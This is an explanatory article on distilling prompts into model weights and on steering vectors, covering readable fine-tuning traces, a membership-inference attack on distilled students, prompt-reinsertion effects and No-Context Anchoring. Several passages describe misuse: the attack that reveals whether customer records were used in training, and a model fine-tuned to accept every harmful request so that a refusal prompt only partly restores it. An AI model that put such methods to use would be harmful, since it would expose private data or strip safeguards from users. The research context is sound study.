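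An outsider with a model's weights from before and after training can often find out what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training data. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts.

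The resulting vectors were interpreted in two ways. One method converts a vector into words the model associates with it. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The other steers the fine-tuned model with a strengthened copy of the vector while the model answers ordinary requests. When the cat-preferring model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

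To test how informative this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent running on GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that could ask 50 questions but saw no activations did so for 39%. The first agent also worked out many of the specifics for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

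The cause seems to be a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by being slightly biased toward baking on every input. When the researchers undid the change along the vector, the models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of training data and web text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant identifying little more than the broad subject. In Llama-3.2-1B, even one part web text to ten parts training data was enough, but the model then learned the training material less well. Training on all kinds of conversations left little or no readable trace even without this mixing.

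Some of this trace is intended when the trained behavior is a disposition. A model that is sarcastic by default should have a constant shift toward sarcasm, so finding one reveals no more than a short chat would. But if all the training questions were about kitchen appliances, the vector would probably also point toward appliances, an artifact that more varied questions should weaken. Most of the 33 models were trained on invented facts, bad advice or a word game, so how clearly a distilled persona shows up this way is untested.

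### Text, probabilities and vectors

The traces also depend on what the student learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the student can copy passages that mention or quote the prompt, but an engineer can find these in the training text and delete them.

Deleting text works less well in context distillation. Suppose the prompted teacher begins 20% of its replies with "As instructed", and the engineer removes those replies. A student fine-tuned on the remaining text never sees this opening. But if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the same replies, the teacher still gives "As" a 20% probability as the first word of each one. The student learns to start a fifth of its replies with "As" and has to finish the sentence on its own. The engineer has to change the prompt until the teacher stops mentioning it, or correct the probabilities as well as the text.

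On-policy distillation probably copies fewer of these phrases, because a student that never writes "As instructed" on its own is unlikely to learn it. Similarly, the model that Lazaridis and colleagues trained never learned its new name.

The teacher's probabilities can still leave a trace of the teacher's context in the student. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained students on-policy on questions in mathematics, medicine and programming. Only the teacher had the reference answers in its context. The researchers tested whether an attacker who has a question and its answer can tell if the pair was used in training.

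The attacker first trains eight comparison models in the same way on similar data without that question. The student then writes several replies with the answer in its context. Finally, the attacker removes the answer and calculates, for each token,

d = log p_student − (highest log p among the comparison models).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the highest comparison model gives it 0.25, d is 0.47. A positive value suggests that the student trained on this question. In one mathematics test, only about 7% of tokens had a positive value, so the attack gives positive values full weight and negative values a small weight.

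Lu and colleagues report the chance that their attack scores a question from the training set higher than one from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. Their attack averaged 0.875 over 15 students. The best earlier attack on each student averaged only 0.614, mostly because these attacks used the probability of the reference answer, which on-policy training doesn't directly raise. When the earlier attacks used the student's own replies too, the best ones reached 0.826.

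The attack takes considerable effort, and it reveals that a record was used in training but not what the record contains. It also targets information that differs from question to question, whereas a system prompt stays the same. It matters most for a company that puts customer records in the teacher's prompt and assumes they are safe because the student never sees them.

A steering vector contains no text, so a steered model has no prompt text to recite. But if the sarcastic replies used to compute the vector were shorter than the sincere ones, the vector will also shorten replies.

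A vector can also apply the trait where the prompt would not. Blank and colleagues found that strong steering toward an animal made a model name that animal even when asked for its least favorite. They limited the strength so that this happened in fewer than 10% of answers to such questions. An engineer can check a sarcasm vector similarly, by asking questions that the prompted model would answer sincerely.

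## What happens when the original prompt is given again?

If training has moved a prompt's effect fully into the weights, giving the model the prompt again should change little. Wang and colleagues call this property *context invariance*. It matters in practice because a company may forget to delete its old system prompt, or a user may type similar instructions.

In the microwave example, the prompt raises the probability of "Oh" from 10% to 70%, which multiplies its odds by 21. A well-distilled student gives "Oh" a 70% probability without the prompt. If the student is context-invariant, the probability stays at 70% when the prompt is given again. If the prompt multiplies the odds by 21 again, the probability rises to 98%, and nearly every reply starts with "Oh". The prompt might also have a quite different effect, since training has changed the weights that process it.

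### Gains from repeating the prompt

Bhargava and colleagues found that repeating a prompt after distilling it into an adapter often strengthened the behavior. Besides gaining 1.4 points on grade-school math, as mentioned earlier, the model followed instructions better. It also beat the original prompted model on programming tasks and, by 0.7 points, on a second set of math problems. The math gains were small, though they are averages over three training runs.

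They then turned this into a training method, *Prompt Pursuit*, in which the student with the prompt becomes its own teacher:

KL(p̄_θ(x | s, u) ‖ p_θ(x | u)).

The bar means that each training step treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. But the teacher improves along with the student, so the target moves between steps. In the example, it would move from 70% to 98% and then to 99.9%. In preliminary tests, accuracy at following instructions rose 15% to 40% above that of the original prompted model. The method is therefore useful for exaggerating a behavior but not for copying it.

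### Losses from repeating the prompt

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 14 settings, all with on-policy distillation, and often found the opposite. Eight settings combined four models with a medical or a safety prompt. Four used notes on playing Sokoban or FrozenLake, a game of crossing a small grid without stepping into a hole. The last two used general advice on solving math problems.

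*Harm* is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly with the prompt, given that it answered correctly without the prompt. In eight of the 14 settings, the prompt lowered accuracy and caused high harm. In the other six, the prompt still helped or made little difference.

Before distillation, the prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt, but giving it the prompt again lowered its accuracy to 65.3%. Out of 500 questions, the prompt made nearly 60 correct answers wrong, or 15.7% of those the model had answered correctly without it, and fixed only about 11 wrong ones.

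Accuracy can rise even when harm is high. For Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, harm was 11.8%, but accuracy rose from 58.9% to 63.8% because the prompt fixed more answers than it spoiled. Almost any change to the input is likely to cause some harm. Qwen3-8B's medical prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant.", and restoring it still spoiled 3.7% of the correct answers. In the games and in math, the models sampled their answers at random, so part of the harm there is due to chance.

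The accuracy losses were more moderate than the count of eight suggests. The prompt lowered accuracy by more than 9 points in four settings, three of them games, and by about 2 points or less in five others. The Sokoban notes also include a winning sequence of moves for one board, which could mislead a model playing on another.

### What the loss leaves out

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the usual loss for on-policy distillation, which compares the prompted teacher only with the unprompted student. Training can therefore change how the student behaves when given the prompt without raising the loss. This explains why the prompted behavior can change, but not why it would get worse.

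One possible fix is to also train the student to match the teacher when it has the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% by the tenth training step before slowly recovering. Accuracy without the prompt also improved more slowly than with any other method they compared. They point out that the student can approximate the teacher differently with and without the prompt. For example, it might favor mock enthusiasm with the prompt and dry understatement without it.

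Their remedy, *No-Context Anchoring*, ties the prompted output directly to the unprompted one by adding a second term to the loss:

β · KL(p̄_θ(xₜ | u, x₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(xₜ | s, u, x₍<t₎)).

The bar again marks a fixed target, so this term pulls the prompted output toward the unprompted one. If the student gives "Oh" a probability of 70% without the prompt and 98% with it, the divergence is 0.58, and training lowers the 98% toward 70%. The constant β, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the pull. The method adds only one pass through the model per training step.

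The divergence also limits the effect of restoring the prompt. On average, the probability of a correct answer can change by at most the square root of half the divergence, measured over whole replies. A divergence of 0.02 would allow a change of at most 10 percentage points.

The table shows accuracy, or the share of games won, without and with the prompt, followed by harm (all in percent).

| Setting | Ordinary distillation: without / with / harm | With anchoring: without / with / harm |
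|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 / 65.3 / 15.7 | 74.7 / 75.3 / 1.6 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 / 75.0 / 10.8 | 78.0 / 77.9 / 4.0 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 / 77.5 / 4.8 | 74.4 / 74.4 / 2.0 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.8 / 40.6 / 22.1 | 51.3 / 50.5 / 8.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B teaches Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 / 32.8 / 35.7 | 52.6 / 53.6 / 2.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 63.8 / 52.6 / 41.2 | 69.5 / 65.4 / 19.7 |
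| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B teaches Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 / 86.5 / 5.6 | 74.5 / 70.1 / 13.3 |

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. Harm rose clearly in one game, FrozenLake with the smaller student, and slightly for Qwen3-8B in math, from 7.1% to 7.5%. In FrozenLake, the notes still contained something the student hadn't learned, since they raised its win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%. Tying the prompted output to the unprompted one removed that benefit. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Llama-3.2-3B on the safety task, where harm fell but accuracy with the prompt dropped by about 3 points.

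Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an anchored model responds less to edited versions of its prompt. If a company changes "be sarcastic" to "be sarcastic but never about food", a model trained to ignore the original prompt might also ignore the part about food.

### Can both findings be right?

The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to. Giving the prompt again raised accuracy in five of the 14 settings Wang and colleagues tested. Bhargava and colleagues saw gains on only some benchmarks, and they reported average scores, which can rise even when a prompt turns many correct answers into wrong ones.

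No experiment has isolated the cause of the remaining difference, so any explanation is an inference. The prompt may help when the student has not fully learned the prompted behavior. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the three students that had outperformed their prompted teachers each lost at least 9.5 points when the prompt returned. All five students that gained from the prompt had scored below their teachers. The students in *Prompt Baking* also tended to fall slightly short of the prompted model, so they had room to improve. One exception is Qwen3-4B in FrozenLake, which scored 12 points below its teacher but still lost 11 points with the prompt.

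The type of prompt probably matters too. One of the instructions in *Prompt Baking* was to reverse the order of the user's words, and a model that follows such an instruction more strictly scores higher. A medical prompt that asks for careful reasoning doesn't supply the right answer, so following it more strictly may not help. A sarcastic assistant seems more likely to become too sarcastic than to give wrong answers.

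The training also differed. Bhargava and colleagues trained adapters with forward KL on the teacher's text, often for only a few minutes. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights with reverse KL on the student's text, usually for 100 steps. An adapter restricts how the weights can change, which may preserve more of how the model originally processed prompts. Shorter training may do the same, since in the settings with degradation the gap tended to widen as training went on. But stopping early doesn't reliably prevent harm, because for the smaller student in FrozenLake, harm peaked at about 70% after 20 to 30 steps and then fell sharply.

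### Giving the model a different prompt

A company may also give a changed model a new system prompt. Bhargava and colleagues tested a harmless case of this when they checked for side effects. They put worked examples from other benchmarks in the models' prompts, and accuracy on those benchmarks fell by at most 3.4%, so the models could evidently still use an unrelated prompt.

A contrary prompt greatly reduces the trained behavior but may not eliminate it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt until it accepted every harmful request in their test. With a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model with that prompt accepted none. They propose that the model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, and that training without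 a system prompt changes this persona.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on behaviors such as mentioning goblins, including one of 15 system prompts in each model's training text. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Context distillation trains the student with no system prompt, so the behavior should carry over well to new prompts, though Zhao and colleagues did not test distillation.

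A prompt that contradicts a model's training can change how the model describes itself more than how it acts. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used preference training to make four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters favor either logic ("thinking") or empathy ("feeling"). They gave each model a prompt for the opposite preference. On a personality questionnaire, the prompt largely overrode the training. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained toward feeling chose the feeling answer 56.5% of the time without a prompt but only 2.2% with the thinking prompt, the same rate as the original model with that prompt.

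Results on decision tasks were less consistent. In one task, the models chose between machines after seeing a few results from each. Llama-3.2-3B picked the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time before training and 31.3% after training toward feeling. With the thinking prompt, the trained model picked it 66.3% of the time and the original model 78.6%, so some of the training's effect remained. In a set of lottery choices, however, the trained and original models behaved almost identically under the thinking prompt.

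Liu and colleagues report that the effect of training kept its direction in 102 of 138 such comparisons, or 74%. This overstates how well the effect held, because in 16 of the 102 there was no effect to keep. In those 16, the model either always or never made a particular choice, and this was the same before training, after training and with the contrary prompt added. Excluding them from both counts lowers the share to about 70%. A trained preference can also keep its direction while becoming much weaker.

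### Combining a prompt with a steering vector

An engineer can also use a prompt and a steering vector together. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as adding a constant to the log odds of a behavior, in addition to the context's contribution. If the sarcasm vector is as strong as the prompt, the two together would raise the probability of "Oh" from 10% to 98%, the same as giving a distilled student its prompt back. In the paper's experiments, steering made little difference when the context was long, because the behavior was already near its maximum.

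The effects mostly add up in practice. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) tested seven behaviors in a 13-billion-parameter model, using vectors computed from pairs of opposite answers rather than from a prompt. Adding the vector to a prompt for the same behavior strengthened five of the seven behaviors more than the prompt alone did. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the average probability of the matching answer was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with the prompt and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy and refusal, adding the vector slightly weakened the prompt's effect. When the prompt asked for the opposite behavior, the vector still raised six of the seven above their normal level.

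Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, came closer to combining a prompt with its own vector. They computed vectors from the difference between requests with and without a formatting instruction, such as answering in lowercase. Without the instruction, steering raised the share of correctly formatted answers from about 10% to about 30% in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. With the instruction, the models already formatted 60% to 90% of answers correctly before steering, and steering clearly helped two of the four. They applied a vector only if it had improved results in a preliminary test, so their findings are less likely to include combinations that hurt performance.

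Their method also avoids overshooting by measuring how far the activations already lie along the vector's direction, then adding or subtracting just enough to reach the average for requests that include the instruction. Suppose that average is 5 for sarcasm. If the activations are at 1, the method adds 4. If the prompt has already moved them to 5, the method changes nothing, and if they are at 6, it subtracts 1.

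When Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from an instruction not to use a certain word, the vector made the model more likely to use it, so they instead subtracted a vector computed from an instruction to include the word. In one example, the model used the word "step" in a software guide despite a written instruction not to, but avoided it when they combined the instruction with this steering.
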